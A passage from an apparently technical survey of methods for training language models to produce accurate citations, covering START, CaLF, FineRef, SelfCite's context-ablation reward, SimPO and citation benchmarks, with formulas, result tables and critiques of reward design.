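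*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as pairs generated by the model in training or a recent version of it. Generating one large batch before training and mixing it with pairs from other sources takes less compute than generating new pairs throughout. However, the batch goes out of date as the model changes, so several citation methods work in rounds and generate fresh answers each time.

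### START: writing sources to fit an answer

Huang and colleagues published START (Self-Taught AttRibuTion) in 2024 and applied it to Llama-2-13B without human labels or a stronger model. This was difficult because the model cited so badly that its own answers contained few good examples.

They therefore began with synthetic data, which the model made by working backwards from an answer to its sources:

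1. The model answers a question from memory, in at most five statements and without citations.
2. It splits the answer into separate claims.
3. A program sorts the claims into random groups.
4. For each group, the model writes a document of about 100 words that covers those claims.
5. The program adds citations to the original answer, linking each claim to the document written for it.

Suppose the model recalls that the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in July 1940, had a narrow deck and collapsed in a high wind that November. One invented document might cover the opening and the deck, and another the wind and the collapse. A sentence that gives both dates must cite both documents. Grouping the facts at random forces the answer to combine sources. Documents written for other questions serve as noise.

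The method produced 5,000 examples. According to the entailment model TRUE, the cited documents fully supported 92.3% of the statements, and 94.1% of the statements had no irrelevant citation. The documents may repeat the model's factual errors, but this matters little for teaching the model to cite.

A more serious weakness is that the model wrote every answer before the documents for that answer existed. It can reproduce those answers from memory, so the examples reward supported citations without requiring the model to rely on the documents.

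### START's three scores

Huang and colleagues first train the model to imitate a fifth of the synthetic examples. They keep this "warm-up" short so that the model's later answers stay varied. The model then writes several new answers to each synthetic question, and a program gives each answer three scores.

*Attributability* is the share of statements that the cited documents entail, according to TRUE. *Comprehensiveness* is the share of claims in the original synthetic answer that the new answer covers. *Robustness* compares the probability of the answer $y$ to question $q$ when the model sees only the relevant documents $d_r$ with its probability when it sees the full set $D$:

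$$R = \frac{P(y \mid q, d_r)}{P(y \mid q, D)}.$$

The combined reward is

$$\text{Reward} = \mathbb{I}(A = 1) \times \frac{C}{R},$$

where $A$ is attributability, $C$ is comprehensiveness, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if every statement has support and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues also set a minimum of 0.8 for comprehensiveness.

Dividing by $R$ is odd because it rewards the lowest ratio, whereas they write that a ratio close to 1 is best, since irrelevant documents then make no difference. An answer that covers every claim and has a ratio of 1 gets a reward of 1. An answer that covers only 80% of the claims and has a ratio of 0.5 gets 1.6, although it is less complete and the irrelevant documents doubled its probability.

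Ratios below 1 should also be common. The model writes its answers with all the documents in view, so it tends to pick wording that those documents make more probable. If it samples from its full distribution, the average of $\log R$ can't be above zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid q, D)}[\log R] = -\,\text{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid q, D)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid q, d_r)\big) \le 0.$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative.

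The ratio can also easily outweigh comprehensiveness. If the irrelevant documents change the probability of each word piece by 1% in the same direction, the ratio for a 100-piece answer changes by a factor of 2.7, while comprehensiveness varies by a factor of at most 1.25 among answers that meet the 0.8 minimum. Multiplying by the smaller of $R$ and $1/R$, after adjusting for length, would match the stated aim better. The requirement for full support limits this problem, but without testing the parts of the reward separately, it is unclear whether the robustness score helped.

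Another gap is that attributability measures only recall, so an answer that cites every document for every statement could get a perfect score. The trained model didn't exploit this, since its citation precision was higher than its recall on two of the three test sets.

### How START chooses pairs

In each round, the model first imitates the top-ranked answer to each question. That answer then becomes the chosen one in two kinds of DPO pair. The rejected answer is either well supported but missing much of the content, or complete but poorly supported.

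In the bridge example, the top answer might give both dates and the cause of the collapse, with correct citations. A rejected answer of the first kind gives only the opening date, correctly cited. One of the second kind gives all three facts but cites the wrong document for the collapse. Using both kinds stops the model from improving its citations by saying less, at least on the synthetic questions. Huang and colleagues made no pairs for robustness because they judged the model robust enough after the imitation step.

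### START's results

| Version | ASQA: facts | ASQA: F1 | ELI5: claims | ELI5: F1 | StrategyQA: accuracy | StrategyQA: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After warm-up | 39.2 | 23.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 61.2 | 9.5 |
| Round 1 | 42.2 | 72.0 | 11.3 | 48.9 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
| Round 2 | 42.9 | 78.5 | 10.0 | 65.3 | 72.7 | 53.0 |
| Round 3 | 44.2 | 80.0 | 9.6 | 65.6 | 69.6 | 58.2 |
| Round 3, no preference pairs | 40.7 | 57.0 | 11.9 | 25.7 | 67.8 | 32.4 |
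| Round 3, no warm-up | 28.6 | 62.4 | 6.4 | 42.2 | 70.4 | 41.9 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. On ASQA, citation F1 rose by 48.5 points, then by 6.5 and 1.5.

Without preference pairs, the third-round model scored 23 points lower on ASQA and 40 points lower on ELI5. It did about as well as models of the same size trained to imitate the answers that Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, two stronger models, gave to the same synthetic questions. The models trained by imitation scored 56.9 and 64.2 on ASQA. START's advantage over distillation therefore seems to come from learning what to avoid rather than from imitating its own best answers.

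The preference pairs also made the model's ELI5 answers less complete. The share of reference claims in those answers fell from 11.9% after warm-up to 9.6%, but ended at 11.9% when the model was trained without the pairs. This is probably because the model learned to stay close to its documents. In the synthetic data, the documents contain every claim in the reference answer, so the model can give a complete answer without using its memory. Real search results for ELI5 often lack the answer, so a model that stays close to them leaves out things it knows. This explanation also fits the rise on ASQA, where searches more often find the answer.

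The headline gain of 25.13% is relative and slightly too high. It averages gains of 8.0%, 20.4% and 47.0% over earlier methods on the three test sets. The 47.0% gain, on StrategyQA, is measured against APO's F1 of 39.6, but the model that imitated Mixtral scored 43.1. Measured against that score, the StrategyQA gain is 35% and the average is about 21%.

Two human annotators also checked 30 answers from each of five systems. They found full support for 76.2% of START's statements and 68.5% of ChatGPT's. They rated START's answers 4.6 out of 5 for comprehensiveness, against 4.4 for ChatGPT's, and 3.5 for correctness, against 3.6. The sample is small, but the result suggests that START's gains don't come only from using TRUE both to select and to grade answers.

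### Why a weak warm-up still helped

After the warm-up, the model's citation F1 on ASQA was 23.5, below the 38.9 that the same model scored with a few examples in its prompt. Yet skipping the warm-up lowered the first-round score from 72.0 to 34.4.

The number of usable answers the model produced explains this. With the warm-up, 42.5% of the sampled responses passed the filter in round 1, compared with 3.24% without it. By round 3, the model without it had nearly caught up in pass rate (83.8% compared with 95.9%), but not in quality. The share of required facts in its ASQA answers fell from 35.7% in round 1 to 28.6% in round 3, apparently because it had learned to pass the filter with less complete answers.

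The two measures also come from different material. The pass rate covers synthetic questions with clean, invented documents like those in the warm-up, while the F1 score covers real search results. The warm-up was very short, with only about 31 updates (two passes over 1,000 examples, at 64 examples per update). That can be enough to make good answers occasional instead of very rare, which is sufficient for self-training. If each answer has a 5% chance of passing, 16 attempts give a 56% chance of at least one success.

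A model warmed up with two passes over the synthetic data and then given one round of self-training did better than a model warmed up with ten passes and no self-training.

### How to spend a fixed number of samples

START doesn't show whether the sampled answers should differ in their wording, their citations or both. Cao and Wang tested this in 2025 with eight samples for each of 4,000 training prompts from SCIFI, their collection of Wikipedia paragraphs. One model wrote uncited drafts and another added citations, so they could divide the eight samples between different drafts and different sets of citations for the same draft.

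The content score is based on comparing an answer's claims with those in the original paragraph. The citation score is the average probability, according to TRUE, that the source entails the statement. The combined score counts a claim as precise only to the extent that both the original paragraph and the source support it. The citation score uses one source per statement and doesn't penalize extra citations, so it isn't comparable with ALCE's F1.

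These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, trained to write cited answers in a single step:

| Samples per prompt | DPO: content | DPO: citations | DPO: combined | Imitation: citations | Imitation: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 draft, 8 sets of citations | 16.1 | 64.0 | 13.3 | 44.1 | 15.7 |
| 2 drafts, 4 sets each | 21.1 | 76.2 | 18.2 | 44.7 | 16.0 |
| 4 drafts, 2 sets each | 21.8 | 71.8 | 18.6 | 45.3 | 15.9 |
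| 8 drafts, 1 set each | 21.0 | 50.7 | 12.6 | 45.9 | 16.3 |

Before this stage, the model scored 19.6 for content, 37.0 for citations and 13.6 combined, so DPO with either extreme lowered the combined score. Cao and Wang stress the importance of varied content, but the most varied drafts gave the lowest citation score under DPO. Imitation was much less sensitive to how varied the drafts were, because it uses only the best sample for each prompt.

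With eight drafts, the answers in a pair differ in wording as well as citations, so the pair provides little direct evidence about which passage to cite. The drop in content with a single draft is harder to explain. Identical text before the first changed citation cancels out in the DPO loss, but identical text after it does not, because the model predicts that text from different preceding text. DPO may also have lowered the probability of both answers. PA-RAG avoided this risk by making the citation the only output in its pairs.

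Cao and Wang tested these mixtures only on Llama-3.1-8B, so the best split may differ for other models. They also took samples from the two-step system even when they trained a one-step model. Those samples were not strictly on-policy, which shows that answers from a closely related system can work well too.

### Preference pairs against the best sample

Cao and Wang used the most successful mixture for each training method on three more models. The table gives citation scores for one-step generation, with combined scores in brackets:

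| Model | Prompted | Imitating SCIFI | Imitating the best sample | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.6 (8.1) | 37.0 (13.6) | 45.9 (16.3) | 71.8 (18.6) |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 31.6 (8.9) | 36.6 (14.3) | 47.5 (15.9) | 72.0 (19.3) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.8 (4.0) | 35.6 (12.1) | 45.8 (14.7) | 57.7 (15.1) |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 4B | 2.9 (0.8) | 33.4 (9.8) | 43.3 (12.1) | 49.7 (13.0) |

DPO did best for every model, but its advantage in the combined score was small for Qwen and Phi. It did much worse than imitating the best sample when Qwen wrote an uncited draft and then a cited version in the same output, with a combined score of 8.3 compared with 14.2.

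That draft-then-cite format, which they call joint generation, was one of two alternatives to writing statements and citations together. The other, decomposed generation, used separate models for drafting and citing. For each format, the table shows the version with the best combined score, which is in brackets after its citation score:

| Model | Direct | Decomposed | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 (18.6) | 41.6 (15.1) | 64.6 (16.6) |
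| Mistral-Nemo | 72.0 (19.3) | 60.1 (18.2) | 61.5 (17.8) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.7 (15.1) | 42.6 (14.9) | 44.6 (14.2) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 49.7 (13.0) | 42.0 (11.8) | 45.3 (13.6) |

Using separate models to draft the answer and add citations produced the worst citations, probably because nothing led the drafting model to write sentences that a passage could support. Gao and colleagues' attempt to add citations to finished answers had failed in the same way. But direct generation was not always best. With the older Llama-2-7B, its citation score was 23.5, against 36.7 for joint generation. Newer models may do better with direct generation because they saw more cited text before fine-tuning.

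The citation gains carried over to questions unlike the training data. Llama-3.1-8B was not trained on ALCE, but its citation score on ASQA rose from 19.8 when prompted to 49.9 after imitating its best samples and 62.0 after DPO. On ELI5 the scores were 17.0, 31.2 and 51.3. Content scores fell slightly after DPO, from 42.1 to 39.4 on ASQA and from 14.6 to 13.9 on ELI5. They fell more after imitation, to 36.7 and 12.1.

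A developer can also sample several answers to a user's question and show only the best. Cao and Wang trained a model to score four candidate answers. Picking the top-scoring one improved every system, but the DPO-trained systems gained less, and Cao and Wang doubted that the gain was worth the extra computation.

### CaLF: repeated imitation without rejected answers

The results so far suggest that rejected answers are essential, but Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, got high scores without them. Their method, CaLF, starts from four well-cited examples and 1,000 questions with known facts. It alternates between two steps:

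1. The model writes varied answers to each question, and a program adds versions with different citations. A factual consistency model, which is a kind of entailment model, checks all of them. An answer passes only if its citation recall, citation precision and coverage of the known facts all exceed a threshold.
2. The model imitates the answers that passed, along with the four examples.

The filter, AlignScore, has only 355 million parameters and differs in design and training data from TRUE, which grades the final model. Its threshold starts at 0.9 and drops by 0.1 at a time if fewer than three answers pass. Training ends when the share of passing answers stops rising, or after eight rounds.

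CaLF also changes the imitation loss, which normally gives citations no extra weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th piece of the answer and $w_t$ is its weight, between 0 and 1. Citation numbers get a weight of 1. For other words, the weight depends on the word's Shapley value, an estimate of how much it contributed to the consistency model's output. In a sentence about who played Galen in *Planet of the Apes*, the actor's name gets a much higher weight than "of" or "was".

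Aly and colleagues tested several 2023 models, and MistralOrca-7B performed best. FineRef, in the last row, is a later method that builds on the same idea.

| Method | ASQA: facts | ASQA: F1 | ELI5: claims | ELI5: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | 40.2 | 55.6 | 20.8 | 43.3 |
| Imitating four examples | 38.4 | 62.6 | 17.3 | 57.7 |
| CaLF | 41.7 | 81.5 | 18.4 | 73.1 |
| FineRef | 43.1 | 84.9 | 21.4 | 76.3 |

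In one run of CaLF on ASQA, imitating filtered answers raised citation recall from 57.5 to 75.8 and precision from 55.2 to 71.9. Weighting the loss raised them further, to 84.1 and 83.8. Even without the weighting, F1 was about 74, well above START's 57.0 without preference pairs. CaLF used a different model, one that already followed instructions, and its filter also checked precision, so we can't tell from this comparison how much rejected answers help in general. Still, it shows that a weak result from imitation may reflect the filter or the loss.

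In a human evaluation of 90 answers from each system, CaLF's citation F1 was 91.5, compared with 72.7 for imitating the four examples. The judges included some of the researchers. CaLF's ELI5 answers were less informative, scoring 3.3 out of 5 compared with 4.13, because the model stuck to its passages even when they contained little of use. When Aly and colleagues trained the model on ASQA and tested it on ELI5, its citation F1 was 57.3, compared with 73.1 after training on ELI5. The four examples take little work to write, but the training questions still need to resemble the ones that users ask.

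Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FineRef* that a model trained only on accurate citations never learns to recognise bad ones, particularly citations that support their sentence but don't help to answer the question. FineRef trains the model to write an answer, label each citation as correct, mismatched or irrelevant, and then write a corrected answer. The model first learns by imitating corrections written by GPT-4o. It then writes its own, and training keeps only those that score above a threshold and improve on the initial answer in both citations and content. A final stage uses reinforcement learning.

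On ASQA, FineRef's first attempts had an average citation F1 of 77.4, below CaLF's final answers, and its corrections scored 84.7. Its advantage over CaLF therefore depends on the second attempt, which makes every answer take longer to generate. Leaving out the label for irrelevant citations hurt content more than citation scores, lowering the share of required facts that answers included from 43.4% to 39.9% and F1 from 85.2 to 82.1.

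### Choices for a developer

Eight samples per question were enough for Cao and Wang, and more can be harmful if the developer always pairs the best answer with the worst. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that this pairing stopped helping or made the model worse as they increased the number of samples from 5 to 200 on general chat data. The worst of 200 answers is probably so bad that the model learns little from rejecting it. The researchers had more success when they chose the best of all the samples and rejected the worst of five picked at random.

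Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five answers as approximating an answer two standard deviations below the average score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below, while the worst of 200 is about 2.7 below. Unlike chat scores, citation scores often tie, because a short answer can have only a few possible F1 values. The useful questions are those on which the model succeeds only sometimes, and extra samples help mainly by identifying more of them.

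For variety among the answers, two to four drafts, each with several sets of citations, are a sensible starting point. Developers who sample complete answers can swap some of the citations afterwards, as CaLF does.

The score should include recall, precision and a measure of content. Setting a minimum for each is safer than using a formula like START's, in which one part can outweigh the rest. The difference in length between paired answers also needs a limit. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) drops ties and pairs whose answers differ by more than 100 words, but that limit is too loose for answers as short as ASQA's. *SelfCite* (2025) isolates citation quality by keeping the statements fixed and pairing the model's original citations with the best of several alternatives, ranked by context ablation.

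Two or three rounds should usually be enough. Most of CaLF's improvement came within three rounds, and START had almost stopped improving on ASQA and ELI5 by its third. Each round requires new answers, new scores and more training. CaLF took nearly 14 hours on one high-end graphics processor, compared with about one hour for imitating the four examples.

The pass rate can rise while the content of the answers gets worse. Between START's first and third rounds, the pass rate rose from 42.5% to 95.9%, but accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 73.4% to 69.6% and the share of reference claims included in ELI5 answers fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. After each round, developers should check content on questions with real search results, and stop training when these scores start to fall.

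## Scoring a citation by removing the cited text

START and CaLF both used a separate entailment model to pick out good citations, so any mistakes that model made went into their training data. In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead score citations with the model they are training. They delete the cited sentences from the document and measure how much less probable the model's statement becomes. Then they keep only the cited sentences and check that the statement stays probable. This method, called context ablation, requires no human labels.

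### Two scores that add up to one difference

The model reads a document with numbered sentences, answers a question about it, and cites sentence numbers after each statement. Write $C$ for the whole document, $E$ for the cited sentences, $C \setminus E$ for everything else, and $r$ for the statement. The *probability drop* measures whether the model needs the cited text:

$$\text{Drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

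The *probability hold* measures whether the cited text is enough:

$$\text{Hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C).$$

The model's input also includes the question and the answer so far. The reward is the sum of the two scores, and the full-document term cancels:

$$\text{Reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

Suppose a statement has a log-probability of −10 with the full document, −12 with only the cited sentences, and −30 without them. The drop is −10 − (−30) = 20, the hold is −12 − (−10) = −2, and the reward is their sum, 18. The slightly negative hold means some other sentence helped a little, perhaps by making clear which bridge "it" refers to. The −10 cancels in the sum, so the model has to process only two inputs per citation, and the one with only the cited sentences is short.

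The hold is positive when the rest of the document is a distraction. In an example from the conference talk on *SelfCite*, a statement about why cacti have spines has a probability of 0.97 with the full text, 0.98 with the cited sentences alone, and 0.01 without them. The reward is $\log(0.98/0.01)$, or about 4.6.

### When the reward misleads

The reward works well when the document states a fact once and the model couldn't have guessed it. These invented log-probabilities show what happens in other cases:

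| Case | Full text | Cited text only | Cited text removed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact, right sentence cited | −10 | −12 | −30 | 18 |
| New fact, wrong sentence cited | −10 | −30 | −10 | −20 |
| Known fact, right sentence cited | −10 | −11 | −11 | 0 |
| Known fact, wrong sentence cited | −10 | −11 | −10 | −1 |
| Fact appears twice, one copy cited | −10 | −12 | −11 | −1 |
| Fact appears twice, both copies cited | −10 | −11 | −30 | 19 |

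If the model already knows the fact, the document hardly affects the statement's probability. Right and wrong citations therefore get almost the same reward, and small fluctuations decide which one training favours. SelfCite picks the top-scoring citation even when every candidate scores near zero. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose a task in which citations also cover the model's internal knowledge, which may suit such facts better.

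When a fact appears twice, citing one copy is enough for a reader, but the reward is much higher for citing both. A single correct citation still scores well above a wrong one, so the main effect is to encourage longer citations. In one published example, a document about ribosomes has two sentences, 89 sentences apart, with almost the same information about what each ribosomal subunit contains. The citation with the highest reward included both, along with three irrelevant sentences next to the second.

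The reward can also be high for a citation that doesn't support its statement. If a source sentence gives the dates of the bridge's opening and collapse and the model mixes them up, deleting that sentence will still make the false statement less probable. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call finding the text that caused a statement contributive attribution, and finding text that supports it corroborative attribution. SelfCite's reward measures contributive attribution, but this doesn't establish that training on it makes a model's citations faithful. A developer who also needs citations to support their statements could require an entailment model to confirm that each one does.

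### Pairs that differ only in their citations

Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, had trained to cite sentences by imitating LongCite-45K, a set of 44,600 machine-made examples. They made the preference pairs as follows:

1. The model answers a question about a document, with citations.
2. For each statement, the model keeps the wording and samples the citation ten more times, with extra randomness. After removing duplicates, about five candidates remain on average.
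3. A program drops candidates that cite more than 384 tokens (word pieces), unless they cite a single sentence.
4. The candidate with the highest reward replaces the original citation.

The answer with the replacement citations is chosen, and the original is rejected. Chuang and colleagues used 2,000 documents and questions from LongCite-45K, but not its answers. A developer can also skip preference training by stopping after step 4 and showing users the improved answer. This is called reranking or best-of-N sampling, and the extra sampling and scoring slow down every answer.

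Even when the chosen and rejected answers contain identical statements, the model can learn to cite more, because the citations with the highest reward tend to be slightly longer. Chuang and colleagues therefore added *length balancing*, which makes both answers cite the same number of sentences. If the rejected answer cites fewer sentences than the chosen one, a program adds random citations to sentences near those it already cites. If it cites more, the program removes some citations at random.

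### SimPO: preference training without a reference model

DPO needs the reference model's probability for every answer, which usually means keeping a second copy of the model in memory. The training inputs were up to 25,600 tokens long, and Chuang and colleagues halved their memory use by switching to SimPO (simple preference optimisation), which has no reference model. The preference pairs don't change during training, so the researchers could probably have saved much of that memory with DPO too, by calculating the reference probabilities in advance.

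Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score an answer by its average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\gamma$ is the target margin by which the chosen answer should beat the rejected one. Dividing by length matters because each additional token lowers an answer's total probability.

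SimPO also addresses a weakness in DPO. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer from −100 to −98 and lowers that of the rejected one from −90 to −93. Under DPO, this is an improvement of 5, but the model is still more likely to write the rejected answer. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. This matters for SelfCite because the rejected citations are the ones the model wrote by default.

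One disadvantage of SimPO is that its loss has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data instead. The target margin $\gamma$ may also be too large for these pairs. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, both within their recommended ranges, the chosen answer's log-probability has to exceed the rejected answer's by an average of 0.25 per token, or 50 in total for 200-token answers. When the two answers differ in only a few citation numbers, training may keep widening the gap long after the model has learned which to choose.

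### LongBench-Cite and its judge

Zhang and colleagues built LongBench-Cite, the benchmark for these experiments, from 1,000 existing questions in English and Chinese. Some concern a single document and others several. The benchmark also includes summaries of government reports and 50 real user requests, whose documents average about 36,000 words or Chinese characters. The model has to cite sentences or runs of sentences, and GPT-4o judges the citations under somewhat different rules from ALCE's:

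- **Recall** is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. An uncited statement scores 1 if it needs no citation, as with "In summary, ...".
- **Precision** counts a citation as relevant if it supports at least part of the statement.
- **Citation length** is the average number of tokens in a cited extract. It exposes models that raise their scores by citing huge stretches of text.

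Zhang and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4o, against human labels on 150 answers. It matched the human labels for 75.0% of statements and 88.8% of citations, while ALCE's method matched 64.7% of statements and 47.4% of citations. The comparison favours GPT-4o because the annotators followed the same rules it did. *CiteEval* (2025) also found that, with GPT-4o as the judge for both, what appears to be this recall score matched human ratings better than an entailment-style score. CiteEval's own method matched them better than either.

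### What the training achieved

The table shows average citation F1 on LongBench-Cite. Claude Citations, a commercial service Anthropic launched in January 2025, ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this test. All of these models are now old.

| System | Citation F1 | Citation length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.6 | 220 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| With reranking | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| With preference training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
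| With both | 79.1 | 94.7 |
| Preference training, TRUE as the reward | 75.0 | 105.9 |
| Claude Citations | 81.3 | 88.8 |

Preference training matched reranking without the extra work for each answer, and reranking the trained model's citations added another 1.2 points. Answer correctness, which GPT-4o also judged, hardly changed, from 69.6 before preference training to 69.8 after. Cao and Wang had found that DPO on pairs with a single draft made answers less complete, but this isn't inevitable when the paired answers differ only in their citations.

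Part of the gain may come from longer citations, which grew by about a quarter during preference training. A longer extract is more likely to contain something relevant, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that this gave commercial models an unfair advantage on the government reports. But length can't explain the whole gain. A model trained with TRUE as the reward produced citations of the same length but scored 2.9 points lower. In a reranking test on HotpotQA, the part of the benchmark whose questions combine several documents, a stricter limit of 256 tokens kept citations almost as short as the original model's. F1 still rose from 64.1 to 66.4, about half of the gain with the usual limit.

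The benchmark is also noisy. Zhang and colleagues reported an average of 72.0 for LongCite-8B, while Chuang and colleagues got 73.8 for the same model. On the government reports, the two evaluations differed by six points, which is more than the gain from preference training on those reports.

SelfCite's reward also outperformed TRUE on ALCE, which wasn't in the training data and uses citations to passages instead of sentences. On ASQA, LongCite-8B's citation F1 rose from about 59.5 to 62.8 after training with TRUE as the reward, and to 66.5 with SelfCite's reward. On ELI5, the corresponding scores were 29.8, 32.0 and 36.3. SelfCite's reward produced the higher scores even though TRUE was also used to grade the answers.

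### Which choices mattered

Chuang and colleagues tested variations on HotpotQA. The citation lengths are averages over the whole benchmark.

| Version | Recall | Precision | F1 | Citation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| SimPO, 2,000 examples | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| Without length balancing | 64.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| 1,000 examples | 62.5 | 78.9 | 65.7 | 90.1 |
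| 4,000 examples | 68.5 | 80.4 | 70.3 | 134.1 |
| 8,000 examples | 63.6 | 75.3 | 64.4 | 195.2 |
| Imitating the reranked answers | 68.8 | 77.3 | 68.4 | 98.7 |
| Rejecting shifted citations | 42.6 | 50.7 | 42.3 | 79.7 |

Without length balancing, the model learned to cite more, and its F1 fell below its starting value. F1 was 11 points higher with balancing, but some of that gain may have come from the kind of errors balancing adds. It inserts random citations into rejected answers, and these point to sentences close to the correct ones, so they also give the model difficult errors to learn from.

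More data helped only up to a point. With 8,000 examples, almost all of the gain disappeared and citations more than doubled in length. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a reference model, which would have limited how far the model could drift. The model kept improving over three rounds of training, each on 2,000 new examples with freshly sampled answers, although the first round helped most. The main results use the training set size that worked best on HotpotQA, which is also part of the benchmark. HotpotQA gained 7.4 points, the most of the benchmark's five parts, while the other four gained 3.4 on average.

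The last row comes close to the test missing from the work on damaged answers. The chosen answers were again the reranked ones, but the rejected answers were copies with every citation moved by 3 to 10 sentences. F1 fell by 22 points, whereas rejecting the model's own citations raised it by 7. Chuang and colleagues attribute the drop to random shifts not resembling the mistakes the model makes. This is strong evidence against that kind of damage, at least with SimPO, but it doesn't rule out artificial errors in general, because A3's random damage helped its models a little.

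Both halves of the reward contributed. When Chuang and colleagues reranked the same candidates, F1 on HotpotQA was 66.6 using only the drop, 67.0 using only the hold, and 68.8 using both. Always picking the longest citation gave 65.1, with lower precision than the original model.

Selecting citations by this reward can still make them worse. The model's original citation for a statement about American missile defence contained one unnecessary sentence. The replacement dropped that sentence, but it also dropped the sentence describing a missile mentioned in the statement and added a different unnecessary sentence.

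### ContextCite and training without annotated citations

SelfCite scores citations that the model has already proposed. ContextCite, an earlier method, scores every sentence in the document:

1. It deletes a random selection of sentences and measures the probability of the statement.
2. It repeats this 32 to 256 times with different selections.
3. It fits a linear formula that predicts the probability, converted to the log-odds scale, from which sentences were present. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero.
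4. Each sentence's weight is its score.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so 32 random deletions can be enough even for a document of 98 sentences. Random deletion also works better when facts are repeated. If a fact appears twice, each copy is missing in about half the runs, and in those runs the other copy makes a visible difference, so both get some credit.

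On LongBench-Cite, ContextCite scored 64.3 with 32 runs of the model per answer and 68.9 with 256. Chuang and colleagues think SelfCite scored higher because it only has to rank a few plausible candidates. But SelfCite started from a model already trained on LongCite-45K's cited answers, while ContextCite used an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B.

A second version of SelfCite makes the comparison fairer. Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from LongCite-45K, and ContextCite supplied the citations, using 256 runs per answer. A program dropped answers in which more than 30% of the statements had no sentence that scored high enough, leaving about 11,000 examples. Training Llama to imitate these examples gave an F1 of 65.7. Reranking raised it to 67.3, preference training to 69.9, and both together to 71.5.

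The preference-trained model was only one point ahead of ContextCite, but it wrote its citations along with the answer, while ContextCite needed 256 extra runs. Reranking saves fewer runs. With five candidates per statement and two runs per candidate, an answer of ten statements takes about 100 runs, though half of them use only the short cited text.

This version needed no annotated citations, but it still relied on a stronger model, since GLM-4, a larger commercial model, had written the questions. The correctness of Llama's answers also fell from 71.7 to 64.6 during the imitation stage and stayed there after preference training. Chuang and colleagues suspect the drop came from leaving out general instruction data, which Zhang and colleagues had mixed in when training LongCite-8B.

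Other researchers have looked for ways to find the text behind a statement with less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up the removal of one source at a time, partly by using a smaller model in place of the original, but smaller models match the original's scores less closely. *Citation Failure* (2025) uses the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each word draws on the others. In some settings this corrected the model's incorrect written citations, and combining attention with written and search-based citations was more reliable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found attention almost as good as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poor for Phi-3-mini, so a developer would need to test it on each model before using it as a reward.

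SelfCite's reward also takes little enough compute to use during reinforcement learning, which Chuang and colleagues suggest as a next step. It would measure whether the cited passage had produced the sentence, which some current training does not do. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) examined three search models whose training rewards for correct answers did not measure this.

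## What people and model judges prefer in citations

In most of the methods described so far, a program decided which answer cited better. Preference data more often comes from asking experts, members of the public or language models which of two answers is better. These groups reward different things. They also judge the whole answer, so the answer they prefer is not always the more accurately cited one.

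Suppose one answer says that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell in a wind of about 40 miles an hour and correctly cites passage 3. A second answer makes the same claim but cites passage 4, which gives no wind speed. It also clearly explains why the narrow deck was a weakness. Many readers would prefer the second answer, and DPO would then raise the probability of everything in it, including the wrong citation. Liu and colleagues found a similar conflict between usefulness and accurate citation in commercial search products.

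### What researchers vote for

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature, read cited answers from two models and vote for the better one. Both models receive the same 30 extracts from papers, and another model standardizes the formatting of their answers. The first votes came from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training. A second expert judged 400 of the pairs and agreed with the first 82% of the time.

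*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and another 169 from ResearchQA, a similar but much smaller dataset. It used mixed-effects regression, which estimates how much each feature of an answer changes its chance of winning while the other features stay fixed. The method also accounts for differences between groups, such as the models that wrote the answers and the subjects of the questions, so that one popular model doesn't distort the result.

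Two of the features describe how an answer cites. *Citation count* is the total number of citations. *Citation diversity* measures how evenly they spread over different sources:

$$D = \sum_{k} q_k \log_2 \frac{1}{q_k}.$$

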